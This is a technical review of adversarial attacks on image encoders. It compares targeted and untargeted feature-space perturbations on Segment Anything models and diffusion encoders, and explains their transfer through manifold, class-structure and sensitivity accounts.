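A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Classifiers learn such features because they raise accuracy, and attackers can reverse them with a faint perturbation. Two classifiers trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that reverses them in one also works on the other.

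To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until a standard classifier assigned each to a wrong class. They then relabelled each picture with that wrong class, so a person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on only these pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Accuracy was 63.3% when they had chosen the wrong classes at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, accuracy was 43.7%, even though a classifier that learned from the visible content would have misclassified ordinary photographs. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about the classes.

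They also trained five network architectures on perturbed pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these pictures. We would expect this if attacks transfer through features that both models use.

This only partly supports the class-structure explanation, because an attack could move a classifier's features far from their original values without pushing it towards a wrong label. ResNet-50, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 2,048 features with a linear layer, so at least 1,048 dimensions of its feature space have no effect on the scores. TAP, in its original form, avoids this problem by including the classifier's loss. If it transfers well between classifiers, that term may be much of the reason.

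The class-structure explanation is also incomplete. It gives a reason why untargeted attacks fail on SAM, but not why a target image helps. Lu and colleagues use the image manifold to explain why it helps.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests a different way to fill this gap. They started from a randomly chosen picture $x_0$ and altered it until its features in the last layer before the class scores matched those of a target picture, which is essentially the objective of AA. When they used a standard classifier, the result still looked more like $x_0$ than like the target. They gave each result the target's label and trained new classifiers on the results. The new classifiers did well on ordinary photographs, even when their architecture differed from that of the classifier used to make the pictures. Pulling features towards those of a real picture had added patterns that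 other networks could use. The experiment had no untargeted version for comparison, and all the networks were classifiers.

These patterns come from natural images, but they need not point along the image manifold. In the mathematical model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, the vulnerable directions are those in which a small pixel change is large relative to the natural spread of the data. Natural images vary little in those directions, so a short step along them moves an image away from the data. If real non-robust features are like this, a perturbation can transfer because it resembles something in natural images and still move the image off the manifold.

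Not every adversarial perturbation uses shared features. Ilyas and colleagues describe work by Nakkiran, who designed perturbations not to transfer and found that a classifier trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such perturbations "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of trained weights. If the sensitivity explanation is right, untargeted feature attacks mostly find these bugs.

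### The sensitivity explanation

For a small perturbation, the features change by approximately $J\delta$. The algebra is simplest if the budget limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead of the change to each colour value. The untargeted attack then solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\|J\delta\|_2$$

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition,

$$J=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

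Each $v_i$ is a pixel pattern of length 1, and the patterns are at right angles to one another. Adding $v_i$ to the picture moves the features a distance $\sigma_i$ in the direction $u_i$, and these directions are also at right angles to one another. The attacker moves the features furthest by using the whole budget on the pattern with the largest $\sigma_i$. The solution is therefore $\delta=\pm\epsilon v_1$, which moves the features by $\epsilon\sigma_1$. The pattern $v_1$ is called the top right singular vector. *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) obtains the same result for untargeted attacks in general. The solution depends only on the surrogate's response near $x$, not on any other image or model.

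The attack starts from random noise because the gradient of $\tfrac12\|J\delta\|_2^2$, which is $J^{\top}J\delta$, is zero at $\delta=0$. Each large gradient step multiplies the share of $v_i$ in the perturbation by about $\sigma_i^2$, relative to the other patterns. After $k$ steps the factor is $\sigma_i^{2k}$, so $v_1$ dominates whatever the starting noise was. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) shows that projected gradient attacks on the distance between a network's clean and perturbed outputs reduce to this procedure, the power method, when the steps are large. The analysis also covers a limit on each pixel value, for which $v_1$ has a close counterpart. In the paper's experiments, adversarial perturbations aligned with the dominant singular vectors.

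The targeted attack minimises $\tfrac12\|f(x)+J\delta-f(t)\|_2^2$. Its first step, from $\delta=0$, is in the direction

$$J^{\top}\big(f(t)-f(x)\big)=\sum_i \sigma_i\,\big(u_i\cdot(f(t)-f(x))\big)\,v_i$$

This is not zero unless the features already match or small changes to the image cannot move them towards the target, so the attack normally needs no random start. Patterns to which the surrogate is sensitive still get more weight in the sum, but each pattern's weight also depends on how much the features of two real images differ in the corresponding direction. If $x$ and $t$ do not differ along $u_1$, the pattern $v_1$ gets no weight, however large $\sigma_1$ is.

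More steps don't change this. The best perturbation within the budget gives $v_i$ the weight

$$\frac{\sigma_i\,\big(u_i\cdot(f(t)-f(x))\big)}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ shrinks as the budget grows. With a small budget, $\lambda$ is large and the weights are proportional to those of the first step. With a larger one, the most sensitive patterns gain the least, because a little of each already brings the features to where the target's are. An untargeted attack does the opposite, since every step concentrates it further on $v_1$.

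The movement that $v_1$ causes in the victim, $\|J_v v_1\|_2$, can be anything from zero to the largest singular value of $J_v$. For small perturbations, the ratio of this movement to that singular value is the first of Liang and colleagues' measures of transfer. They computed perturbations on a ResNet18 and tested them on five classifiers trained on a different dataset. The ratio was 0.54 for another ResNet18 and 0.61 for a ResNet50, but between 0.32 and 0.35 for two older convolutional networks and a fully connected one. Similar architectures thus seem to share more of their sensitivities, although the ratios measure classifier outputs, not encoder features.

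### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the derivation. Suppose pixel space has three axes, each controlling a separate feature, and only axis 1 lies along the image manifold. The "gain" of an axis is how far the features move when the image moves one unit along it.

| | Axis 1 (on-manifold) | Axis 2 (off-manifold) | Axis 3 (off-manifold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's gain | 2 | 5 | 0.2 |
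| Victim's gain | 2 | 0.2 | 5 |

An untargeted attack that starts from noise with equal components (1, 1, 1) becomes (4, 25, 0.04) after one round of the power method and (16, 625, 0.0016) after two. Scaled to length 1, the perturbation lies almost entirely along axis 2. It moves the surrogate's features by 5 and the victim's by 0.2.

Now suppose the target image differs from the original only along axis 1. The targeted step follows axis 1 and moves both models' features by 2. It moves the surrogate's features less than the untargeted step does, but moves the victim's ten times as far.

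If the victim instead has the same gains as the surrogate, the untargeted step has a larger effect on both models, 5 compared with 2 for the targeted step. A target then weakens the attack, because it keeps the attack away from the most damaging direction.

An artificial target shows where the sensitivity and manifold explanations differ. Suppose the target is a feature vector that differs from the original's equally in all three features and belongs to no natural image. The first targeted step is then proportional to (2, 5, 0.2). At a length of 1, it moves the surrogate's features by 4.7 and, with the gains in the table, the victim's by 0.8. That is much less than the 2 from the natural target, but four times the 0.2 from the untargeted attack. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having any fixed target, because the surrogate's gains enter the first targeted step once but enter the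 untargeted attack repeatedly.

The example favours natural targets by giving each axis its own feature. Suppose instead that axes 1 and 2 feed the same feature, which the surrogate computes as $2x_1+5x_2$ and the victim as $2x_1+0.2x_2$, and ignore axis 3. The target still differs from the original only along axis 1, but the attack only has to raise the feature, and axis 2 raises it fastest. The targeted step is therefore proportional to (2, 5), like the untargeted one, and both move the surrogate's feature by 5.4 and the victim's by 0.9. A natural target no longer helps, because the surrogate has an off-manifold shortcut to the same feature.

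### How much sensitivity models share

Real networks do have sensitivities that other networks lack. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) used a model's Jacobian to find the distortions that the model predicts will be most and least visible. Feather and colleagues note that these distortions differed considerably between models that predicted human ratings of image quality equally well.

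Feather and colleagues then searched for the pair of distortions that best separates a whole set of networks. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in the textured parts of a picture, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth areas such as a plain background. The pattern was consistent over 100 pictures and reappeared with three separately trained copies of each network. This is the closest real counterpart to axes 2 and 3 in the example, but the match is inexact because the method searches for distortions on which networks disagree, so it will find some if they exist. An untargeted attack searches for the surrogate's largest response, which the victim may share.

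In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) computed top singular vectors for hidden layers of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50, using a batch of 64 pictures for each pattern. Each network's best pattern, which altered each pixel by at most ten brightness levels, changed the network's label for 44% to 60% of 50,000 pictures. The patterns also worked reasonably well on the other networks, in some cases better than those networks' own patterns. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the patterns resemble edges, which all such networks learn to detect.

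This result contradicts the idea that the most sensitive direction is always specific to one model, but it may not apply to TAP on SAM. A pattern that has to work for 64 pictures at once may lose whatever is specific to one picture, while TAP computes a new perturbation for each. Khrulkov and Oseledets also got their best results from layers near the input, so an untargeted attack on an early layer may transfer well even if one on the encoder's final features does not. This is another reason to find out which layers Lu and colleagues used.

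Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) provide some of the best evidence that the surrogate's sensitivities matter in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They perturbed 990 pictures, with a budget of 16/255, to pull their features towards those of each of ten natural target images. Their surrogates were several ResNet50 classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training, which means training on perturbed pictures to make a model more robust. They then measured the cosine similarity between the perturbed picture's features and the target's in other networks. For the victim VGG16, the average similarity was 0.33 with a standard surrogate, 0.53 with a slightly robust one and 0.33 with a very robust one. For ViT, a vision transformer, the averages were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09.

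The targets were the same natural images throughout, so a natural target is not enough for good transfer. The sensitivity explanation accounts for the improvement quite well. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces a network's singular values. An attack on an adversarially trained surrogate therefore has fewer extreme sensitivities specific to that surrogate to exploit. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust surrogates do worse because they ignore many of the non-robust features that ordinary victim models use. The experiment had no untargeted feature attack for comparison, and moving close to the target's features is a stricter test than moving away from the original ones. It therefore contradicts only the simplest version of Lu and colleagues' explanation, not their result.

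### Attacks on features and attacks inside the network

Gupta and colleagues argue that representation-space attacks, which change a model's internal activations, transfer only under special conditions, unlike data-space attacks, which change the input. Their conclusion seems directly relevant to feature attacks.

The proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input but store their features in different coordinates. The first outputs $w\cdot f(x)$. The second has features $Q^{-1}f(x)$ and compensates in its final layer. A change to the pixels has the same effect on both outputs. A change $r$ added directly to the features shifts the first output by $w\cdot r$ and the second by $w\cdot Qr$, and these generally differ. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the effect on the first, or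 3% for 768 features. The effect on the second network is also as likely to harm the attack as to help it.

Experiments by Gupta and colleagues agreed with the proof. They trained ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Pixel perturbations transferred between the classifiers, but perturbations to a hidden layer mostly did not, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. Among language models, attacks on the internal input did transfer between 13 fine-tuned versions of the same model. Any two of these versions had representations with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

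TAP and AA, however, are data-space attacks in this sense. They change pixels and use the features only to score the result, so the theorem does not predict that they will fail. A difference in feature coordinates alone would not weaken them. If the victim's features are a rotated copy of the surrogate's, then $J_v = RJ$ for some rotation $R$, and $\|J_v\delta\|_2=\|J\delta\|_2$ for every perturbation $\delta$, so both attacks would move the victim's features exactly as far as the surrogate's.

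Suppose a developer multiplies one of an encoder's features by ten and has the next layer divide it by ten. The system's answers stay the same, but an untargeted attack on the features will now concentrate on the pixels that control the stretched feature. Two encoders can therefore contain the same information but be most sensitive to different changes in the image.

### Predictions

The clearest test of the sensitivity explanation is to attack victims closely related to the surrogate. It predicts that a target helps less as the victim shares more of its sensitivities with the surrogate, and that untargeted attacks eventually transfer better. The manifold explanation predicts that targeted attacks keep their advantage as long as the two encoders disagree off the manifold, and encoders trained separately on the same images can still disagree there.

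Lu and colleagues' results do not fit the sensitivity explanation well. AA beat TAP by about 4.5 points even on SAM-L and SAM-H, the closest relatives of SAM-B. The lead was half a point larger on FastSAM, the least similar victim, as the sensitivity explanation would predict, but that difference is too small to rely on. AA also did more damage than TAP on SAM-B itself, the surrogate. In the linear derivation, no attack can move the surrogate's features further than the untargeted optimum, so either TAP did not find that optimum or moving the features further does not necessarily damage the masks more.

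The class-structure explanation predicts that untargeted attacks will do about as well as targeted ones on classifiers. The manifold explanation gives no reason to expect a difference between classifiers and SAM, since both learn from natural images.

Unnatural targets distinguish the manifold explanation from the sensitivity explanation. The worked example suggests they could work better than no target but worse than a photograph, so an experiment needs to compare all three.

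| Explanation | Victims closely related to the surrogate | Classifiers | Unnatural targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Targeted attacks keep their advantage if the encoders disagree off the manifold | Targeted attacks have an advantage, as on SAM | Little or no advantage over an untargeted attack |
| Class structure | Depends on whether the models learned classes, not on how closely related they are | Untargeted attacks do about as well as targeted ones | No clear prediction |
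| Sensitivity | The advantage shrinks, and reverses if the models share their most sensitive directions | Depends on how much sensitivity the two classifiers share | At least part of the advantage remains |

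## Experiments that change the target

If the manifold explanation is right, photographs should make the best targets, and flat colours or repeated patterns should work poorly. Few researchers have compared different kinds of target, and most who have did so on image generators, not Segment Anything models. Others have kept natural targets but varied how closely the perturbed picture must match them, or have computed a new target for each picture.

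### PATA and the choice of what to match

Zheng and colleagues designed PATA to make SAM segment the perturbed image as if it were the target image. Their mIoU therefore measures overlap with the target's masks, and a higher value means a stronger attack.

The first attack was a targeted version of Attack-SAM, which pushes the decoder's output for chosen clicks towards the target's mask. With 100 random clicks, the overlap was 57.57% for those clicks but 47.03% for 64 others. Training on more clicks improved the results for unseen clicks but worsened them for the training clicks. PATA ignores the decoder and minimises the squared Euclidean distance between the features of the perturbed picture and those of the target, which raised the overlap to 75.71%.

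That is a large gain, but it is in transfer between prompts. Both 47.03% and 75.71% come from SAM-B, the model on which Zheng and colleagues computed the perturbations. On the two victim models, SAM-L and SAM-H, PATA's overlap was below 27%.

### Feature dominance

To explain the drop, Zheng and colleagues proposed that the perturbed picture's features are too weak. They add the perturbed picture $a$ to an unrelated "competition" picture $c$, pixel by pixel, and check which of the two the features of the sum resemble more. The feature dominance is

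$$fd=\cos\big(f(a),f(a+c)\big)-\cos\big(f(c),f(a+c)\big)$$

averaged over several competition pictures. Two ordinary photographs should score about zero on average, because neither has a systematic advantage. PATA starts near zero and then falls with each iteration, so the closer the features get to the target's, the more easily an ordinary photograph overwhelms them.

A real photograph of the target's scene would keep a dominance of about zero. The perturbed picture has features similar to the target's, but it does not behave like a photograph when mixed with another picture. This matters for the manifold explanation because matching a natural image's features has not made the picture equivalent to one, even for the surrogate.

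Zheng and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards higher dominance. One version, PATA+, uses other natural images as competition. The final version, PATA++, uses a new random crop of the original picture at each step.

| Overlap with the target's masks | PATA | PATA+ | PATA++ | PATA++ with smoothed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On SAM-L | 26.36% | 29.46% | 30.92% | 33.53% |
| On SAM-H | 22.78% | 25.91% | 26.58% | 30.16% |

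Raising the weight of the new term from PATA++'s 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the overlap to 14.24% and 13.33%, well below plain PATA. Adding momentum to PATA weakens it on both victims and also lowers its dominance. This fits the idea that dominance helps transfer, although it is only one case.

The improvement did not appear in the later comparison by Lu and colleagues, where PATA and PATA++ both did slightly worse than plain AA on all four models, by at most half a point. This may be partly because the two papers measured different things. A perturbation can make a victim's masks look more like the target's without making them less accurate. The versions may also differ, since Lu and colleagues describe PATA as already including the dominance term, which the original paper introduces in PATA+. The gaps are small enough to treat the three attacks as equal on this test.

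### A deformed copy as the target

Lu and colleagues argued that a random photograph is a natural target but not necessarily a good one. Its objects may have outlines similar to those in the original, or its features may be too far from the original's for a faint perturbation to approach. Their attack, UAD (Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation), therefore makes a target by warping the original picture.

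The warp is a flow field, which gives every pixel a small arrow saying how far to move and in which direction. Where a pixel would land between grid positions, interpolation fills in the colours, so the attacker can adjust the arrows by gradient descent. With $\hat{x}_w$ for the picture warped by flow field $w$, the attack solves

$$\min_w\; \mathrm{SSIM}(\hat{x}_w,x)+\lambda_C L_C(w)+\lambda_F\Big(1-\cos\big(f(\hat{x}_w),f(x+\delta')\big)\Big)$$

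SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two pictures are in local structure, so minimising it rewards structural change. The control loss $L_C$ penalises arrows that differ from their neighbours or from the average, which keeps the movement smooth. The last term rewards targets that the attack can reach. At each of the 40 deformation steps, a four-step attack finds a trial perturbation $\delta'$, and the term measures how far the resulting features remain from the target's. Once the target is fixed, an ordinary 40-step targeted attack moves the picture's features towards the target's.

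Optimising a single flow field soon stalled, so Lu and colleagues optimised several at once and used fixed masks to join pieces of the warped pictures. The resulting image is a patchwork of shifted and warped fragments of the original.

| Attack | SAM-B (surrogate) | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 61.06 | 70.70 | 72.87 | 32.64 |
| UAD | 51.53 | 66.07 | 68.96 | 28.83 |
| Lead of UAD over AA | 9.53 | 4.63 | 3.91 | 3.81 |

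UAD is the strongest attack in the paper on every model (scores are mIoU in per cent, and lower is stronger). But its lead over AA is less than half as large on the victims as on the surrogate, the opposite of the pattern between AA and TAP. For clean scores between 80% and 90%, 49% to 67% of AA's damage carries over to SAM-L. At that rate, UAD's 9.53-point lead on the surrogate would become a lead of 4.7 to 6.4 points on SAM-L, and the actual lead is 4.63. The deformed target seems to make the attack stronger without making it transfer any better.

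In at least one example, the target's content affected a victim model's output. Lu and colleagues perturbed a picture of a sculpture and asked FastSAM to find "Marble". FastSAM selected an area that was background in the original but contained part of the statue in the deformed target. They used a larger perturbation budget of 12/255 for that picture.

Changing the surrogate made little difference. Perturbations computed on SAM-L left SAM-H with an mIoU of 68.98%, almost the same as those computed on the much smaller SAM-B. Attacking SAM-B and SAM-L together lowered it only to 68.35%. Randomly resizing the image during the attack, which often helps against classifiers, weakened the attack here. It raised the mIoU on SAM-L from 66.07% to 70.19%, which removed nearly all of UAD's advantage over AA.

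### How natural is the deformed target?

Lu and colleagues say that unnatural targets weaken the attack. Without the control loss, they write, the deformation becomes too wild to contain natural shapes, which moves the target off the image manifold and leads to "sub-optimal attacks". This would directly support the manifold explanation, but the paper's only evidence for it is pictures of the deformed targets, and it gives no mIoU for the attack without this loss.

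Adding the reachability term brought the perturbed picture's features closer to the target's relative to the original's, and four trial steps worked almost as well as 40. These measurements were of the surrogate's features, so they do not show whether a reachable target improves transfer.

The patchwork is also an odd target if naturalness is what counts. Its textures come from a real photograph, but no camera would produce its seams and displaced fragments. It still beat the targets used for AA on all three victims. Because the patchwork is also easier to reach and its structure differs more from the original's by design, this result doesn't refute the manifold explanation, but it does suggest that these properties can outweigh some loss of naturalness.

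Another uncertainty concerns the final step. The written objective is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L_F(\hat{x},x+\delta)-L_F(x,x+\delta)$$

where $L_F$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the features. The first term pulls the picture towards the target and the second pushes it away from the original. The pseudocode contains only the pull. If the experiments followed the formula, UAD is partly an untargeted attack, and some of its lead over AA could come from the push.

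### Matching statistics instead of positions

AA compares feature grids position by position. If the original shows a cat on the left and the target a dog on the right, the attack has to create "dog" features and place them on the right. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* that matching positions wastes effort when the aim is to change a classifier's label.

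Their alternative treats a grid as an unordered collection of vectors. Let $s_1,\dots,s_M$ be the perturbed picture's feature vectors at the $M$ positions and $t_1,\dots,t_M$ those of the target. The Pair-wise Alignment Attack minimises

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[k(s_i,s_j)+k(t_i,t_j)-2k(s_i,t_j)\Big]$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two vectors. The version that worked best uses $k(s,t)=(s\cdot t)^2$. Some algebra shows that the sum then compares how strongly each pair of features tends to occur together in the two pictures, wherever in the picture that happens. Suppose one grid has the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) at its two positions and another has them the other way round. Their Euclidean distance is 2, but the new distance is zero. A simpler version, the Global-wise Alignment Attack, matches only the mean and variance of each feature over the grid.

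Gao and colleagues tested the attacks on 5,000 pictures and four ImageNet classifiers, limiting perturbations to about 18/255. When the target was the class the classifier ranked second for the original picture, perturbations computed on DenseNet-121 made ResNet-50 output the target class for 37.98% of pictures, compared with 18.86% for AA. With random target classes, the rates were 6.08% and 1.78%. The advantage over AA held for every pair of classifiers. But with VGG-19 as the surrogate and random target classes, a plain momentum attack on the classifier's output did slightly better than either.

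These results weaken the idea that the features should match those of a particular natural image as exactly as possible, though they don't compare natural with unnatural targets. A grid with all its vectors shuffled would satisfy the relaxed objective perfectly, but it might not correspond to any natural picture. The objective still transferred better by the strict measure of target success. It might help less on SAM, whose masks depend on where the features are.

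The choice of target class had an even larger effect. Between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, target success fell from 37.98% for the second-ranked class to 21.10% for the tenth, 11.2% for the hundredth and 1.74% for the thousandth. All of these targets were photographs, so a natural target can transfer well or hardly at all, depending on how highly the surrogate ranks its class for the original image.

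### Flat and patterned targets in image protection

Tests with unnatural targets come mainly from efforts to protect pictures against image generators. People can edit someone else's photograph with a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, or train the model on an artist's work to imitate the style. A faint perturbation added to the picture before publication is meant to spoil the result. The model generates a picture by removing noise step by step in a compressed space. An encoder turns a 512 by 512 pixel picture into a 64 by 64 grid of four-entry vectors, a network removes noise from the grid, and a decoder turns it back into a picture.

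Much of this protection acts through the encoder. *CAT* (2025) reports that nine protection methods, including some designed to attack other parts of the generator, all moved the encoder's features further than random noise with the same budget did. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) found that attacks become much weaker when they cannot use the encoder's gradients.

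Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced PhotoGuard, whose encoder attack pulls a picture's features towards those of a flat grey image. They edited protected and unprotected pictures with the same prompts and measured how much the results differed using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where a higher number means a larger difference. The FID was 130.6 for the encoder attack and 82.57 for random noise of the same strength. A target with no objects, edges or texture can therefore disrupt an encoder. Salman and colleagues did not compare the grey target with a photograph or with an untargeted feature attack.

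Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, made the most direct comparison. They perturbed Van Gogh paintings, with a budget of 17/255, to move the encoder's features towards one of four targets, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results using DreamBooth. A higher FID between the generated pictures and the originals means better protection, as does a lower "precision", which is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals. The last two columns repeat the test after cropping and resizing the perturbed paintings, which damages the perturbation.

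| Target | FID | Precision | FID after cropping | Precision after cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 274.40 | 0.88 | 279.54 | 0.88 |
| Black image | 325.58 | 0.28 | 308.17 | 0.84 |
| Repeated "MIST" logo | 392.93 | 0.26 | 353.85 | 0.58 |
| Photograph of sculpture | 380.31 | 0.02 | 336.47 | 0.44 |
| Photograph of architecture | 497.54 | 0 | 321.46 | 0.58 |

The logo pattern has a better FID than one photograph and a worse one than the other, but after cropping it does better than both. The two photographs differ by 117 FID points, far more than the 13 between the sculpture and the logo. The precision results fit the manifold explanation better, since both photographs do better than the logo before cropping and at least as well after it. The black image is the weakest target on both metrics. Liang and Wu attribute the differences to contrast and repetition, but acknowledge that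 four targets are too few for firm conclusions.

*Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) varied the target pattern, using three artificial targets with low, medium and high repetition. Low repetition did better than high repetition on faces, with an FID of 327.7 compared with 270.7, but worse on pictures of objects, with 200.1 compared with 208.3. The paper suggests choosing a target with texture about as complex as the picture's. This resembles the reachability term of Lu and colleagues, but the targets here are clearly not photographs.

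### A pattern that beats untargeted attacks

*Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (Zheng, Liang and Wu, 2023), judging by its title, seems to independently support the finding on SAM. Its attack, ACE, pulls the output of the noise-removing network towards a fixed high-contrast pattern based on the logo from *Mist*. A variant, ACE+, also pulls the encoder's features towards this pattern. The main untargeted baseline, ASPL, raises the network's training error in whatever way works best for each picture. All of these attacks used a budget of 4/255.

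The targeted attacks, ACE and ACE+, clearly beat the untargeted ASPL against SDEdit, a method for editing a single picture. The similarity between edited and original faces fell from 93.38 without protection to 84.12 with ASPL, 74.70 with ACE and 67.47 with ACE+. The ranking was less clear against LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, which was applied to 20 protected pictures. On a score that rises as the generated faces get worse, ASPL got 33.62, ACE 31.46 and ACE+ 35.68. When 1,304 artists compared pictures generated under ASPL and ACE, they judged ACE's to be worse in 55% of the examples.

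Zheng, Liang and Wu also tried a photograph of a face and a painting as targets for ACE. They report that their pattern produced the most chaotic texture in the generated pictures, but they support this with sample pictures and no scores. An older attack that combines a target with ASPL's untargeted objective failed with all three targets at this budget, so the pattern alone does not make an attack effective.

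Their explanation, which doesn't involve the image manifold, is that when the protected pictures all push the network towards the same error, the network learns one correction during fine-tuning and applies it to everything it generates. Untargeted errors vary from picture to picture and may partly cancel out. In support of this, the error ACE causes and the bias the network learns point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.30.

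This mechanism cannot explain the result on SAM or ACE's success against SDEdit, because neither case involves training the victim model on the perturbed pictures. ACE's fixed pattern beat an untargeted attack against SDEdit, possibly because a large, regular pattern in the features does more visible damage than a scattered change of the same size.

### Natural targets, artificial targets and transfer

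Attackers clearly don't need a natural target to disrupt the encoder on which they compute the perturbation. But the choice of fixed target matters, since a black image did much worse than a logo or a photograph, and the best pattern for faces was the worst for objects.

The evidence for transfer is thinner. Zheng, Liang and Wu tested ACE on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion. With LoRA fine-tuning on version 2.1, the damage score was 16.78 without protection, 43.89 with perturbations computed on version 2.1 and 45.05 with those computed on version 1.5. So an artificial target transferred without loss, but the two models are closely related. Liang and Wu note that people who fine-tune Stable Diffusion usually leave its encoder unchanged, so most tests of image protection do not involve an unseen encoder.

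*Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* also tests its patterns on SDXL, a larger model. For pictures of objects, the FID was 218.4, compared with 190.9 for PhotoGuard's attack with the *Mist* target. The comparison doesn't include unprotected pictures, so it shows which attack did better on SDXL but not how much of the damage transferred.

An artificial target may also lie on the manifold. Photographs contain blank walls, printed logos and patterned fabric, so an encoder's training pictures may well include scenes much like these targets. Every result with a grey, black or patterned target could therefore be compatible with the manifold explanation. Results with television static or a cut-up and shuffled photograph would be harder to reconcile with it, but none of these studies used either as a target. The closest test is the unsmoothed deformation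 of Lu and colleagues, for which a single mIoU on SAM-L would have been informative.

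## Untargeted attacks that carry over between Segment Anything models

Several attacks without a target image transfer between SAM models, some with almost no loss of effectiveness, although Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation needs guidance from natural images to transfer. How well these attacks transfer depends largely on how closely the victim is related to the surrogate.

### One model, many prompts and pictures

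In *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, Croce and Hein (2023) attacked SAM-H with the simplest form of the untargeted feature attack, which measures change by squared Euclidean distance. They ran 100 steps of a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. The test used 589 objects in 100 photographs from ADE20K, a set of annotated scenes, with one click on each object. The mIoU fell from 59.86% on clean photographs to 16.71% with a budget of 1/255 and 7.33% with a budget of 8/255. In other tests, one perturbed picture usually spoiled the masks for several clicks or boxes.

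Croce and Hein also looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on any picture. They optimised the pattern to maximise the sum of the feature distances over 100 training photographs, then added it to the 100 test photographs. At 1/255 it had almost no effect, leaving an mIoU of 58.98%, but at 8/255 it lowered the mIoU to 11.24%.

These results show transfer between prompts and between pictures, but not between models, because SAM-H was both surrogate and victim. Croce and Hein's only test on another model used SEEM, the segmentation model trained with class labels. Judging by sample pictures, the universal perturbation from SAM changed most of SEEM's output very little. Croce and Hein attribute this to differences between the two encoders. A target may not have helped, since Lu and colleagues' targeted deformation attack also failed on SEEM.

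The attack can fail even within one model if the picture is processed differently. SAM has an optional mode that segments several crops of the picture separately, and it still found some of the objects this way, especially small ones. Each crop contains only part of the perturbation. Computing the perturbation on random crops made the attack more effective.

Croce and Hein's scores also add to the doubts about the untargeted attacks in Lu and colleagues' comparison. At the same budget of 8/255, TAP left an mIoU of 63.49% on its own surrogate, 56 points higher than in Croce and Hein's results. The differences in models, photographs and prompts are probably too small to explain that gap.

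### Fine-tuned copies of SAM

Developers often adapt SAM to a specialised task by training it further. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia and colleagues tested whether an attacker who has only Meta's public model can disrupt these adapted models without knowing their task or training data. They attacked three models, one that outlines organs in CT scans, one that finds shadows and one that finds camouflaged objects. The medical model comes from SAM-B and the other two from SAM-H. Their developers fine-tuned the encoder with small added components and retrained the decoder completely, so the encoder is the main thing the adapted models share with the original.

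The plain attack in this study uses momentum, 10 steps and a budget of 10/255 to push the features away from their original values. Xia and colleagues measured how far it moved the features in the surrogate and in each victim. For the camouflage model, the two distances were nearly equal. For the medical and shadow models, the victim's features moved much less than the surrogate's.

This is feature disturbance, which Lu and colleagues' histograms also show. In their histograms, the untargeted attack barely moved the victim's features. The camouflage result therefore shows that untargeted attacks can affect models other than the surrogate.

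The difference between the camouflage and shadow models is harder to explain, since both come from SAM-H and use the same type of added component. Xia and colleagues point out that camouflaged-object pictures and the task of segmenting them are close to what SAM was built for. But a more distant task may also change the encoder more during fine-tuning, and the experiment does not separate the effect of unusual pictures from the effect of changed weights.

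### Why the surrogate's gradient points the wrong way

Xia and colleagues explain the loss with a short proposition. An encoder is a chain of $m$ blocks, each of which works on the output of the one before. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of block $i$ in the public SAM, and let $H_i$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to it. If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the final features, written as a row, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. It is $g\,J_m\cdots J_1$ for the surrogate and $g\,(J_m+H_m)\cdots(J_1+H_1)$ for the victim. The attacker follows the first but needs the second, and the deviation between them is

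$$g\,\big[(J_m+H_m)\cdots(J_1+H_1)-J_m\cdots J_1\big]$$

With two blocks this is $g\,(J_2H_1+H_2J_1+H_2H_1)$, so a change in either block is enough to cause a deviation. Small changes can also accumulate. For example, suppose fine-tuning makes each of 12 blocks turn the gradient by five degrees. If all the turns are in the same plane, the surrogate's gradient ends up 60 degrees from the victim's, a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the turns are in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the total is about 17 degrees.

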